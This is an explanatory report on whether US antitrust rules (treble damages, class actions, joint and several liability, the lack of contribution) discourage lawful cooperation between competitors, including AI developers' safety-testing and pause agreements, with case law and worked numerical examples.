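# Do treble damages, class actions and joint liability deter lawful cooperation between competitors, including AI safety agreements?

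## What does a firm risk when it cooperates with a competitor?

Cooperation between competitors falls mostly under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the United States antitrust rule against agreements that restrain trade. A firm that breaks this rule risks criminal fines, a court order to stop, and private suits in which a winning plaintiff receives three times the harm it proves.

Competitors still regularly run joint ventures, set technical standards together and meet in trade associations. The Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, accepts in its guide for businesses that such dealings often help competition. The rules are clear only for the most blatant agreements, such as price fixing. The agency judges all others case by case, by their purpose and effect. So for many agreements, a firm's lawyers may think the agreement is probably lawful but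 be unable to promise it.

### What counts as an agreement

Courts read 15 U.S.C. § 1 as outlawing only unreasonable restraints of trade, an interpretation the U.S. Supreme Court traced back to 1911 in *Ohio v. American Express Co* (2018). The statute's wording covers every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade" (FindLaw, *15 U.S.C. § 1*). Read literally, that would outlaw most commerce, since any contract limits what the parties may do afterwards.

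There must also be an agreement. A firm that decides alone to sell less or hold back a product does not break section 1. The FTC counts spoken agreements and those a court can infer from conduct, as well as written ones. The hard cases are those in which rivals behave alike and no document shows an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic Corporation v. Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet subscribers alleged that the regional companies left over from the break-up of AT&T had agreed to stay out of one another's territory. Their main evidence was that the companies had in fact stayed out. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was not enough for the lawsuit to proceed, because each company could have made the same choice independently. Firms in a concentrated market may watch each other and act alike without breaking the law.

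Two statements by AI developers show how a firm's public commitment can come close to an agreement with its rivals. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, promises in its charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, which would create an agreement. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, according to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). The FTC warns firms against similar public offers, such as an announcement that a company will raise prices if its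 rival does. An offer that nobody accepts is not an agreement. But if a rival then paused too, a plaintiff could present Anthropic's statement as the offer and the rival's pause as the acceptance.

### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Once a court finds an agreement, it has to choose a test of whether it is legal. Under the per se rule, an agreement is illegal without any inquiry into its effects or the reasons for it. The U.S. Supreme Court reserves this rule for restraints that "always or almost always tend to restrict competition and decrease output". Nearly all such restraints are agreements between direct competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output.

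Companies that imported lubricants into Puerto Rico agreed to stop importing or selling them there. They wanted to press the legislature to repeal an environmental deposit fee. The FTC challenged this as an agreement to restrict output that was inherently likely to harm competition and had no offsetting benefit to consumers. The agency treats limiting supply as just as illegal as fixing prices, because a smaller supply drives prices up. Defendants in a plain price-fixing case also cannot argue that their prices were reasonable or that competition had become ruinous.

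Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, a case-by-case test of whether an agreement harms competition on balance. It has three steps:

1. The plaintiff must prove that the agreement substantially harms competition in a particular market.
2. If the plaintiff does so, the defendants must show that the agreement also has a benefit for competition.
3. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that they could have reached the same benefit by less restrictive means.

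The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston* (2021) is an example of the full test. The association (NCAA) has about 1,100 member colleges, which had agreed to limit what each could give student athletes. The NCAA did not dispute that the limits pushed pay below the competitive level. This was price fixing by any ordinary standard, but the Court applied the rule of reason because competitors in a sports league have to agree on some things to hold games at all. The NCAA argued that amateur players are part of what draws fans to college sport. The trial court accepted this justification for the caps on athletic scholarships and left them in place. It struck down the limits on education-related benefits, such as graduate scholarships, because they were far stricter than the purpose required, and the Supreme Court unanimously agreed.

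In *Alston*, the Supreme Court said that judges should condemn an agreement outright only after "considerable experience" with agreements of its type, so the parties to a novel agreement have some hope of the more lenient rule of reason. The Court also refused to excuse a restraint because it serves a social goal other than competition, just as it had once rejected engineers' argument that a ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Firms that want such an excuse must ask Congress. A group of AI developers therefore could not defend an agreement merely by telling a court that it made a catastrophe less likely. They would have to show that it helps competition, for instance because customers buy more AI services when they can trust them.

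Litigation under the rule of reason is also slow. The federal government and several states sued American Express in October 2010. The company lost a seven-week trial before winning in the Supreme Court in June 2018, by five votes to four.

### Who can bring a case

Four kinds of enforcer can act on the same agreement, and their powers differ.

| Enforcer | Criminal charges | Court orders to stop (injunctions) | Damages |
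|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Yes, and it alone under federal law | Yes | Only for the federal government's own losses |
| Federal Trade Commission | No | Yes | No, though it can sometimes seek redress for consumers |
| State attorneys general | Only under their own states' laws | Yes | Yes, for the state as a buyer and for its residents |
| Private plaintiffs | No | Yes | Yes, three times the harm |

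A company convicted of a criminal antitrust offence can be fined up to $100 million, or up to twice the gain or loss from the offence if that is more, and an individual can go to prison for up to ten years. The Justice Department usually brings criminal charges only for deliberate, clear violations such as price fixing and bid rigging, so it would be unlikely to prosecute developers over a safety agreement they announced openly.

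Suits for money are much more common. According to the FTC, businesses and individuals seeking damages bring most antitrust cases. According to the US government's submission to the OECD's *Relationship Between Public and Private Antitrust Enforcement* (2015), private plaintiffs filed 844 antitrust cases in federal district courts in 2014, and the yearly number over the preceding decade ranged from under 500 to over 1,300. Private plaintiffs sued AI developers in 2026. Each state also has its own antitrust statute. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Competition and the Antitrust Laws*, these statutes resemble federal law, but some forbid conduct that federal law allows.

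### Three types of AI safety agreement

A safety agreement is any arrangement by which competing AI developers try to reduce risk. The case for such agreements starts with the race between companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each has a commercial reason to release quickly and to spend less on precautions than it would if the others slowed down. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists seven forms of cooperation that might help, from reporting accidents to pooling computing power. These fall into three types for legal purposes.

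*Sharing safety information and joint testing* covers incident reports, exchanges of safety methods, and tests of one another's models. Courts would most likely apply the rule of reason and, in most cases, find nothing wrong, provided the developers did not discuss prices, release dates or commercial research plans. The FTC lists R&D plans among the topics that can bring scrutiny when competitors discuss them. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, and later that year OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. They tested only models already on the market. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may be the reason, but this is a guess, and a company also has plenty of commercial reasons to keep an unreleased model away from its closest rival.

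*Common standards or evaluations* are shared rules for how to test a model or what to publish about it. Courts would probably judge these under the rule of reason too. The FTC accepts that professional associations may adopt reasonable ethical codes to protect the public, and expects most such codes to do more good than harm. But it challenged an organisation of store planners whose mandatory code kept members from offering free or discounted design work. A common test for dangerous capabilities is very different from that code. A standard that also required developers to withhold any model that failed would be much more like it, and would in effect be an agreement of the next type.

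In *pause agreements*, competitors commit to slow, stop or delay developing or releasing models. These agreements carry a serious risk of per se illegality because on their face they limit output. How serious the risk is depends on the design, and Felstead analyzes four versions of a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In their scheme, if a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer and rivals with similar models pause until they have put safeguards in place.

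- If each developer decides for itself whether to halt, with only public pressure to push it, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If the developers sign a contract to halt, a court might well apply the per se rule.
- If each signs separately with the same outside auditor, who tells them all when to stop, they have an argument for the rule of reason, although one firm's failed test would still suspend another firm's work.
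- If a statute or regulation orders the halt, developers who obey do not violate antitrust law.

The features that make a pause work also make it legally dangerous. Felstead observes that commitments, notices, verification and penalties for cheating would hold a pause together, but would also prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. Including larger developers likewise makes a pause more effective but legally riskier. In *Alston* the Court remarked that a joint venture with around 6 per cent of its market usually cannot harm competition, since other firms would make up for anything it stopped selling. A pause among developers that small would carry little legal risk but achieve almost nothing.

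### The hypothesis and its rivals

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful conduct because they fear being sued or mistakenly found liable. The hypothesis here is that firms avoid agreements with competitors that are probably lawful because a small chance of a very large loss outweighs a modest private gain.

Suppose an agreement would bring a firm a gain *G*. The chance that a court holds the firm liable is *p*, the loss in that case is *L*, and the expected cost of defending a suit is *C*. A firm that cares only about its average result will refuse whenever

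*G* < *pL* + *C*.

In a hypothetical case that leaves *C* aside, a firm would gain $5 million by cooperating but has a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 billion. The expected loss is $10 million, so the firm stays out, although it would win 99 times in 100. If the possible loss were $300 million, with the same law and the same odds, the expected loss would be $3 million and the firm would go ahead. Safety agreements are especially easy to deter in this way because *G* is small for the firms that sign. Most of the people who would be spared by preventing a disaster pay those firms nothing.

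Felstead argues from the position of a developer's general counsel, who must decide whether the company wants years of litigation with treble damages, class actions and state attorneys general, even over an agreement that might survive in court. This is a plausible picture of how such a lawyer thinks, but Felstead names no developer that dropped a particular agreement on legal advice in either 2026 article.

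One alternative explanation is that the prohibition itself deters firms from cooperating. If so, a developer's lawyers advise against an agreement because they think it is illegal, and they would give the same advice if the damages were a tenth of the size.

The other rival explanation is that something besides antitrust law holds firms back. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no laboratory paused. Any of them could have paused alone without breaking section 1, which suggests that they refused because they were racing one another. Antitrust law may still have contributed. Felstead attributes the refusal to each developer's doubt that the others would follow, and antitrust law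 makes it risky to sign a binding contract, the usual remedy for such doubt.

The three explanations lead to different predictions. If the size of the possible loss deters firms, smaller damages should bring out agreements that firms now avoid, even if the law forbids the same conduct as before. If the prohibition deters them, smaller damages would do little, and developers would wait for an exemption or a statute ordering a pause. If the race is the cause, they would decline to bind themselves even with complete immunity. Different explanations may also fit different types of agreement. Sharing test results is probably lawful, so a firm that refuses may well fear the size of the loss. But a lawyer who advises against signing a pause agreement may be right that it is unlawful.

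## How does trebling work, and when does it deter lawful conduct?

### What a winning plaintiff receives

A firm that thinks it would probably win a lawsuit still has to consider what losing would cost. In a private antitrust suit, section 4 of the Clayton Act of 1914 sets the amount. The section, which now appears in the U.S. Code as *Suits by persons injured* (2024), entitles anyone an antitrust violation has injured in "business or property" to recover "threefold the damages by him sustained", plus the cost of the suit and a reasonable lawyer's fee. The judge cannot change the multiple, which is the same for every kind of violation. A firm whose lawyers misjudged a novel joint venture therefore pays three times the harm, just as a secret price-fixer does.

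A defendant pays its own legal fees even if it wins, and must also pay the plaintiff's if it loses. Plaintiffs can sue for up to four years after their claim arises (15 U.S.C. § 15b), so a firm can face claims long after it has left an agreement.

The rule on interest favours defendants. A judge can add interest only from the day the plaintiff serves its complaint, and only after considering whether either side delayed the case or acted in bad faith. The Antitrust Modernization Commission, an expert body that Congress set up to review the antitrust laws, found no reported decision that had awarded such interest in the 26 years since Congress first allowed it (*Civil and Criminal Remedies*, 2007).

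Courts usually triple the overcharge, which is the difference between the price a buyer paid and the price it would have paid under competition, multiplied by the quantity bought. Suppose a company bought 10,000 software subscriptions at $120 each, and competition would have kept the price at $100. The overcharge is $20 × 10,000, or $200,000, and the award is $600,000 plus attorney's fees.

Invoices show the price and the quantity, but nobody has observed the competitive price, so each side hires economists to estimate it. If the competitive price in this example were $110 instead, the award would fall by half.

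The lysine cartel, whose members fixed the price of an additive for animal feed, ran in the United States from 1992 to 1995. *Not Treble Damages* (Connor and Lande, 2015) puts its overcharge to American buyers at about $80 million on sales of $495 million, or 16 per cent. This is on the low side for a cartel. *Five Myths About Antitrust Damages* (Lande, 2006) gives a median of 25 per cent for 674 estimates of cartel overcharges that Connor and Lande had collected. In a large market, a much smaller percentage can lead to a very large award. An overcharge of 5 per cent on $10 billion of sales is $500 million, which trebling raises to $1.5 billion.

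### Why multiply the harm at all?

Single damages would compensate buyers, at least roughly, but they would not deter a firm that expects to get away with it most of the time. The economist William Landes set out the standard solution in 1983. The penalty should equal the harm to others divided by the probability *p* that the authorities or a plaintiff will detect the violation and prove it:

penalty = harm ÷ *p*.

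If a cartel expects to overcharge by $100 and has a one-in-three chance of having to pay damages, single damages cost it $33 on average and leave it a $67 profit. A penalty slightly above $300 removes that profit. Connor and Lande put the chance that a cartel is caught and convicted at 20 to 25 per cent, which would justify a multiplier of four or five. Trebling alone therefore looks too low to deter secret cartels, though their members also face criminal fines and prison.

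By contrast, an agreement that competitors announce in a press release is easy to detect. The Modernization Commission put the chance of detecting open conduct, such as mergers and most joint ventures, at close to 100 per cent. If *p* is near 1, the formula gives a multiplier near 1. Richard Posner, a leading antitrust scholar who later became a judge, reached the same conclusion in 1976. He wrote that only single damages should be available for violations that are hard to conceal, because trebling attracts too much effort into finding and suing over them. Sidak quotes the passage in *Antitrust Treble Damages and Economic Efficiency*.

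Lande replies that a joint venture is easy to see, but proving harm under the rule of reason is difficult and expensive, and the defendants may hide the most important facts. Plaintiffs' lawyers who are paid only if they win might refuse such cases if damages were not trebled.

This is a good argument for some multiplier even for public agreements. If plaintiffs win only half the cases they should win, the formula gives a multiplier of two. But where it is hard to tell whether an agreement is harmful, courts will also condemn some harmless ones, and trebling triples the damages in those cases.

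Section 4 also differs from Landes's formula in a way that matters for safety agreements. The formula starts from the *net* harm to others, so any benefit to outsiders reduces the penalty, whereas Section 4 counts only the plaintiffs' losses. Suppose AI developers agree to delay a model, which costs their customers $500 million but spares the public a $2 billion accident. Landes's formula would set no penalty, but under Section 4 the developers would owe $1.5 billion if a court found the agreement illegal.

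### When nobody knows where the line is

Landes's formula also assumes that the firm knows what the law forbids, but under the rule of reason firms often don't know this. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper for the FTC's Bureau of Economics, studies how this uncertainty changes a firm's behavior. Their journal article on the subject is *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986).

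In their model, a firm chooses how far to go, *x*. Going further earns the firm more and harms others more. A court will draw a line somewhere, but the firm finds out where only after it has acted. If it went past the line, it pays for all the harm it caused, *H*(*x*); otherwise it pays nothing. If *F*(*x*) is the chance that it went too far, its expected payment is *F*(*x*) × *H*(*x*).

Going a little further raises this expected payment in two ways. The firm causes more harm, but it pays for that harm only some of the time, which makes it too bold. It also raises the chance that it will have to pay for *all* the harm, including the part it would have caused anyway, which makes it too cautious. Let *x*\* be the level that is best for society as a whole. Calfee and Craswell show that the net effect at that level depends on the sign of

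[1 − *F*(*x*\*)] × *H*′(*x*\*) − *F*′(*x*\*) × *H*(*x*\*).

Here *H*′ and *F*′ are the harm and the chance of liability that a small further step adds. The firm goes too far (under-complies) if the expression is positive and stops too early (over-complies) if it is negative.

Suppose a firm's conduct causes $100 million of harm and has a 40 per cent chance of leading to liability. A further step would add $10 million of harm.

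- If the step leaves the chance of liability at 40 per cent, the firm's expected payment rises from $40 million to $44 million. It will take the step if it gains more than $4 million, although the step does $10 million of harm.
- If the step raises the chance of liability to 50 per cent, the expected payment rises from $40 million to $55 million. The firm will turn down a gain of $14 million, although the harm is only $10 million.

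Trebling improves the first result because it raises the cost of the step from $4 million to $12 million, which is enough to deter it. It makes the second result worse because the cost rises from $15 million to $45 million, so the firm will give up steps worth far more than the harm they do.

A firm is likely to over-comply when its total exposure is large and a small retreat makes it much safer. It is likely to under-comply when it has a good chance of escaping liability whatever it does, or when the law is so uncertain that a modest retreat hardly changes the odds. Neither requires biased courts. Calfee and Craswell found that over-compliance can be likely even when courts are equally prone to err in either direction.

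The right multiplier also depends on which harm the firm must pay for. If it pays only for the harm beyond what the law permits, a firm just over the line owes almost nothing, and in the model, uncertainty can never make it too cautious. Only under that rule is the right multiplier one divided by the probability of liability. When the firm pays for all the harm, the right multiplier is always smaller, and it is below one wherever single damages already cause over-compliance. In *Deterrence and Damages*, Craswell (1999) later concluded more generally that dividing harm by probability is often not the best way to set a penalty.

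Antitrust damages are closer to the rule of paying for all the harm when a court condemns an agreement as a whole, since plaintiffs then compare the price they paid with the price they would have paid without the agreement. A developer considering a safety agreement can also bring its risk almost to zero by not signing. Because the exposure is large and so easy to avoid, the model predicts over-compliance. Redesigning the agreement protects the developer less. If lawyers think every version of a pause agreement is about equally risky, a milder version barely reduces the developer's risk, and its choice is effectively between signing and staying out.

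Uncertainty itself burdens a careful firm. In *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov argue that it is unsurprising when large, well-advised companies accept less favourable rules as long as the rules are clear. A developer might therefore prefer a strict statute that says exactly which exchanges are lawful to a lenient standard that a jury applies years later.

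### The firm's decision

A firm often has to accept or refuse an agreement as drafted. The inequality in the previous section combined the chance of being sued with the chance of losing. Separating them makes it easier to see what trebling changes. The firm cooperates only if

*B* > *s* × (*c* + *q* × *L*),

where *s* is the chance that somebody sues, *q* the chance of losing once sued and *c* the cost of defending the suit. *B* is the private gain, called *G* before, and *L* is still the payment if the firm loses.

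In a hypothetical example, a firm that signs an agreement has a 30% chance of being sued (*s* = 0.3), would spend $30 million on its defense (*c*), and would have a 5% chance of losing the suit (*q* = 0.05). If single damages are $500 million, trebling raises the liability *L* to $1.5 billion. The expected cost of signing is then 0.3 × ($30 million + 0.05 × $1.5 billion) = $31.5 million, compared with 0.3 × ($30 million + 0.05 × $500 million) = $16.5 million under single damages. A firm that would gain $20 million from the agreement would sign under single damages but refuse under treble damages, even though it would win 19 out of 20 such suits.

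The effect of trebling depends heavily on *q*:

| Chance of losing once sued | Expected cost with treble damages | Expected cost with single damages | Added by trebling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $13.5 million | $10.5 million | $3 million |
| 5% | $31.5 million | $16.5 million | $15 million |
| 20% | $99 million | $39 million | $60 million |

In every row, $9 million of the expected cost is for defending the suit, much of it spent on discovery, and changing the damages would not remove it. When the lawyers are almost certain of winning, this is most of the total and trebling hardly matters. Trebling matters a great deal when the firm has a 20 per cent chance of losing, but the law also has more reason to discourage an agreement that courts would condemn one time in five. The objection to trebling's chilling effect is therefore strongest for agreements that are very probably, but not certainly,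 lawful. The payment *L* can also include harm from the other defendants' sales, which matters most for a small developer that signs with larger ones.

The table keeps *s* and *q* fixed, but trebling may well change both. The U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform (2021), part of the main American business lobby, argues that automatic trebling gives plaintiffs' lawyers "overwhelming incentives to bring weak cases" and pushes defendants to settle them. If so, switching to single damages would lower *s* as well as *L*. If *s* fell from 0.3 to 0.2, the expected cost under single damages would be $11 million instead of $16.5 million.

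But trebling probably lowers *q*. Hauser, Lee and Krattenmaker argue that judges lean towards defendants because a mistaken ruling for a plaintiff costs three times the harm in dispute. Lande cites scholars who also think judges have narrowed antitrust rules for this reason. If this wariness lowered *q* from 5 to 3 per cent, the expected cost in the example would be $22.5 million, still above the $16.5 million for single damages.

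The American Antitrust Institute (2026), which campaigns for stronger enforcement, thinks *s* is very low for beneficial cooperation. In comments to the federal agencies, it argued that customers have no reason to challenge an agreement that gives them lower prices or better products. Rivals who lose business to an efficient joint venture may want to sue, but courts dismiss their claims early because antitrust law does not protect firms from competition.

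This argument is persuasive for a joint venture that makes a better product. It fits a pause agreement much less well, because the people who benefit are mostly not the customers who bear the delay. A business customer that waits an extra year for a better model has lost something, even if the delay makes everyone safer, yet the Institute assumes that this kind of plaintiff will not sue. The argument fits an exchange of safety test results better, since the exchange takes nothing from customers and may improve what they buy.

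### Why *B* is small, and why the lawyer may be more cautious still

Suppose a safety agreement lowers the chance of a $100 billion accident by a tenth of a percentage point, which makes it worth $100 million to society. A developer gains only the share of the avoided loss that it would have borne itself, through lawsuits, lost customers and a lower share price. If that share is 10 per cent, *B* is $10 million, and the firm in the example refuses to sign under either single or treble damages. If it is 20 per cent, *B* is $20 million, and the firm signs only under single damages. At 40 per cent, it signs under both.

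In this example, trebling changes the developer's decision only if it would bear between 16.5 and 31.5 per cent of the loss. For a true catastrophe its share is probably below 16.5 per cent, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If so, the developer would stay out even under single damages. With more ordinary cooperation, such as sharing ways to stop users from getting around a model's safeguards, the developer may gain more of the benefit through a better product.

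The lawyer who advises the firm may also weigh the risk differently from its owners, treating a large loss as worse than its dollar amount. Few people will credit the lawyer for approving an agreement that goes well, since nobody sees an accident that didn't happen, but people will remember who approved one that ends in a class action. Shareholders can also spread their money over many companies, while the lawyer has one job.

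Calfee and Craswell show that this kind of risk aversion strengthens over-compliance when the firm pays for all the harm. In the example above, a lawyer who treats a $1.5 billion defeat as a $3 billion loss would put the expected cost at $54 million. But this is an argument from incentives, and executives can overrule their lawyers. A company that badly wants an agreement will often find a way to sign one.

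### Does anybody really pay three times the harm?

Lande has argued for decades that critics of trebling start from a false number. Lande (1993), in *Are Antitrust "Treble" Damages Really Single Damages?*, concluded that a winning plaintiff's award is probably at most equal to the harm that the violation caused. The 2006 article gives the main steps:

- *Lost interest.* The average cartel lasts perhaps six to nine years, and judgment comes three or four years later. Since courts almost never add interest for this period, the real value of the award falls from about three times the overcharge to about two.
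- *Sales that never happened.* Some buyers give up a product because the price is too high. They lose something too, but no court compensates them. By one estimate that Lande uses, this loss is about half as large as the overcharge.
- *Umbrella effects.* When a cartel raises its price, firms outside it can charge more as well, and their customers almost never recover anything. Lande suggests an effect of 10 to 30 per cent as realistic for an ordinary case.

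Together, the three adjustments reduce the true multiple to roughly 1.2. For every $100 of overcharge, the award is worth about $200 after the loss of interest, while the harm is about $170: $100 of overcharge, $50 from lost sales and $20 from umbrella effects. Lande makes five further adjustments and arrives at a multiple of one or less.

Even if this is right, it applies to guilty firms. Lande compares the award with all the harm a violation does to society. A firm considering a lawful agreement expects to do no such harm, and it compares the possible award with its own benefit. Uncompensated losses elsewhere do not make a $1.5 billion judgment any smaller for this firm. Only the point about interest lowers its expected cost, because it would pay later. At 7 per cent interest, $1.5 billion due in eight years costs about $870 million today. In the decision example, that would lower the expected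 cost of cooperating from $31.5 million to about $22 million.

Lande also points out that defendants rarely face a trebled judgment, because almost all successful cases settle. Connor and Lande measured how large the settlements were. Connor's database covers more than 1,000 cartels discovered since 1990, and they used the 71 that had both a completed American damages suit and a neutral scholar's estimate of the overcharge. They then divided what the victims recovered by what the cartel had overcharged them, so 100 per cent means single damages.

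| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median recovery | 37% of the overcharge |
| Simple average | 66% |
| Average weighted by the size of the overcharge | 19% |
| Cartels whose victims recovered at least single damages | 14 of 71 |
| Cartels whose victims recovered more than double damages | 7 of 71 |
| Cartels whose victims recovered less than a tenth | 12 of 71 |

Victims of the lysine cartel recovered $82.5 million on an $80 million overcharge, or 103 per cent, one of the better results. The median recovery was 52 per cent of the overcharge when the government had already won a case against the cartel and 23 per cent when victims sued without any earlier government finding. Victims recovered the smallest share from the largest cartels.

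The study has limits, most of which Connor and Lande acknowledge. Their sales figures were less reliable for 30 of the 71 cartels, although leaving these out raised the median only to 42 per cent. They left out coupons and discounts that were hard to value. They also did not adjust for the years between overcharge and payment, which would make the recoveries smaller still. All the cases concern cartels, so the results may not apply to joint ventures or standards. Connor and Lande were both affiliated with the American Antitrust Institute, but the results are so one-sided that a favourable choice of method is unlikely to explain them.

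The study refutes the idea that antitrust defendants typically pay three times the harm, but it does not show that trebling has little effect on what they pay. A settlement reflects the chance of losing at trial, so even a trebled claim can settle for a small fraction of the overcharge. In the earlier example, a sued firm with a 5 per cent chance of losing would rationally pay up to $105 million to settle, which is what it expects a trial to cost. That is 21 per cent of single damages and would look like a poor recovery in Connor and Lande's table. Without trebling, the firm would pay at most $55 million, or 11 per cent.

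Courts may hold settlements down. When judges decide whether a class settlement is adequate, they almost always compare it with single rather than treble damages, a practice that goes back to a 1974 appeals court decision in *City of Detroit v. Grinnell*. The law professor Christopher Leslie has called this de facto detrebling, and Connor and Lande suspect it is a large part of why settlements are so low.

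Another reply comes from *The Incoherence of Punishment in Antitrust Law*, a 2003 article that responds in part to Lande. It argues that antitrust damages are not necessarily too high or too low, but vary so much that nobody can predict them for a particular defendant. Connor and Lande's data fit this view, with recoveries ranging from under 1 per cent to 365 per cent of the overcharge. A firm that cares only about its average result can ignore this spread, but the low median will not reassure a cautious lawyer, or a board whose company might not survive the worst case.

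### Why the Modernization Commission kept trebling

The Modernization Commission considered most of these arguments and recommended no change to the trebling rule. It gave five purposes for the rule: to deter violations, to punish violators, to take away their gains, to compensate victims fully, and to give private parties a reason to enforce the law.

The Commission also considered and rejected three narrower reforms. The first would have limited plaintiffs to single damages in rule-of-reason cases. The Commission found the worry about chilled cooperation reasonable, but thought that a statute could not easily define which cases fall under which rule. It also feared that too few plaintiffs would sue. The second would have applied single damages to open conduct. The Commission accepted that such conduct is nearly certain to be detected, but objected that a public joint venture can conceal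 a cartel. The third would have let the judge decide whether to treble damages, which the Commission thought would make trials longer and results less consistent.

Three of the commissioners partly disagreed. Dennis Carlton and Deborah Garza wanted a lower multiplier for open conduct. John Warden, joined by Garza, would have allowed treble damages only where clear and convincing evidence showed that the conduct was clearly unlawful. Either change would have helped a developer that publicly announces a safety agreement, at least if the agreement is not clearly unlawful. Congress has not changed the general rule since, although a few statutes limit damages for particular kinds of cooperation.

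The Commission's main reason was that those who argued that treble damages deter useful conduct gave it no actual cases or proof that this happens systematically. Davis (2007), in a critique of the Commission's work, quotes a remark that the panelists, despite their very different backgrounds, all thought antitrust law does not deter violations enough.

Business groups and defence lawyers had good reason to supply examples, so their failure to do so is weak evidence against the chilling hypothesis. It is weak because when a firm drops an agreement that its lawyers advise against, there is no lawsuit and the advice is confidential.

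## Why can one defendant end up paying for everyone?

Members of an agreement that violates antitrust law are jointly and severally liable, which means that a plaintiff can collect the whole trebled award from any one of them. A firm with a tenth of the sales can owe the full amount, including damages for people who never bought from it. Federal antitrust law gives that firm no right of contribution, which is the right to recover the excess from the others.

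A firm's worst-case liability therefore depends on who else signs. A small AI developer that joins a safety agreement with three much larger ones could be liable for damages on their sales as well as its own.

### Why the Supreme Court refused to let defendants share the bill

In 1975 the construction company Wilson P. Abraham sued Texas Industries, which had sold it ready-mixed concrete in the New Orleans area. Abraham alleged that Texas Industries had conspired with other producers, which it did not name, to raise prices. During the lawsuit Texas Industries learned that Abraham suspected three rivals, one of them Radcliff Materials. A grand jury had indicted all four firms or their predecessors for price fixing two years before the suit, and all had pleaded no contest. Texas Industries asked the court to make the three rivals pay a share of the damages if it lost.

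The trial court refused to allow contribution, and so did the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Wilson Abraham Construction Corporation v. Texas Industries Inc* (1979). Another appeals court had allowed it in a different antitrust case, so the U.S. Supreme Court took the case to settle the conflict. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) it ruled unanimously against Texas Industries.

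The Court held that federal judges have no power to create a right to contribution, and took no position on whether such a right is a good idea. The right could come only from Congress or from federal common law, the small body of law that federal judges make themselves. Congress had never mentioned contribution in the antitrust statutes, although it had included it in the securities laws of 1933 and 1934. The Court added that Congress chose treble damages to punish violators, so it was unlikely to have wanted to lighten their punishment. Federal common law covers matters such as shipping, disputes between states and the government's own rights, but not a dispute among concrete producers.

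Texas Industries' better argument was that judges had written nearly all the substantive law under the Sherman Act, including the rule of reason, so they could also write the rules on who pays. The Court answered that Congress had deliberately left the offences vague but had set out the remedies in detail, and had not added contribution to them in ninety years.

This answer is a little awkward, because judges decided that antitrust defendants are jointly liable. If they could make one defendant pay all the damages, it isn't obvious why they couldn't let that defendant recover part of the money from the others. The Court replied that joint liability only ensures that victims can collect the full amount Congress gave them, whereas contribution would be a new remedy for the wrongdoers.

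The Court left the policy to Congress and listed questions a statute would have to answer, including whether firms should divide the damages by market share, by profit, by their role in the conspiracy, or equally, and whether a losing defendant can demand money from one that has already settled. The Court also noted the concern that severe penalties could "chill wholly legitimate business agreements". Congress has not created a general right of contribution since.

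### How each settlement raises the stakes for the rest

Settlements make joint liability much harsher, because courts subtract them after trebling the harm and subtract only what the settling firms paid.

Suppose a court condemns an agreement among four firms. Firm A's customers lost $400 million, B's $300 million, C's $200 million and D's $100 million. The total harm is $1 billion, so trebled damages are $3 billion. A, B and C then settle for $100 million each. The court subtracts $300 million, and D alone faces the remaining $2.7 billion, 27 times the harm to its own customers. If the court subtracted the settlements before trebling, D would face $2.1 billion, $600 million less.

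In general, if *H* is the total harm and *S* is the sum of the settlements, the last defendant faces

3*H* − *S*.

Its own share of the harm does not appear in the formula at all.

D's position gets worse at every step. The table assumes that the firms still in the case have agreed to split any judgment in proportion to the harm to their own customers.

| Firms that have settled | Claim that remains | C's part | D's part |
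|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.0 billion | $600 million | $300 million |
| A | $2.9 billion | $967 million | $483 million |
| A and B | $2.8 billion | $1.87 billion | $933 million |
| A, B and C | $2.7 billion | Already settled | $2.7 billion |

When A settles, the claim falls by only $100 million, but the remaining firms lose a co-defendant that would have borne $1.2 billion of it. The plaintiffs can still pursue almost the whole sum from the others, so A's discount costs them money only if those firms cannot pay. The plaintiffs' lawyers can therefore offer a bargain to whoever settles first, and each remaining firm must worry that a co-defendant will take the next offer. Even a firm that is confident of its case may settle to avoid being the last one left.

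Claim reduction would remove most of this pressure. Under that rule, a court subtracts the settling firms' full share of the harm from the remaining claim, whatever they paid. A, B and C account for $900 million of harm, or $2.7 billion after trebling, so D would face $300 million. The plaintiffs would bear the loss from a low settlement, because taking $100 million from A would mean giving up $1.2 billion of their claim. They would still have reason to settle a weak case, since with a 5 per cent chance of winning, A's part of the claim is worth only about $60 million to them, less than the $100 million settlement.

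The table shows how this affects D before it signs anything, using the numbers from the earlier decision example (a 30 per cent chance of being sued, $30 million in defence costs and a 5 per cent chance of losing). It assumes that D is the last defendant, after the others have settled for $300 million.

| | What D pays if it loses | D's expected cost of signing |
|---|---|---|
| Treble damages, current settlement rule | $2.7 billion | $49.5 million |
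| Single damages, current settlement rule | $700 million | $19.5 million |
| Treble damages with claim reduction | $300 million | $13.5 million |
| Single damages with claim reduction | $100 million | $10.5 million |

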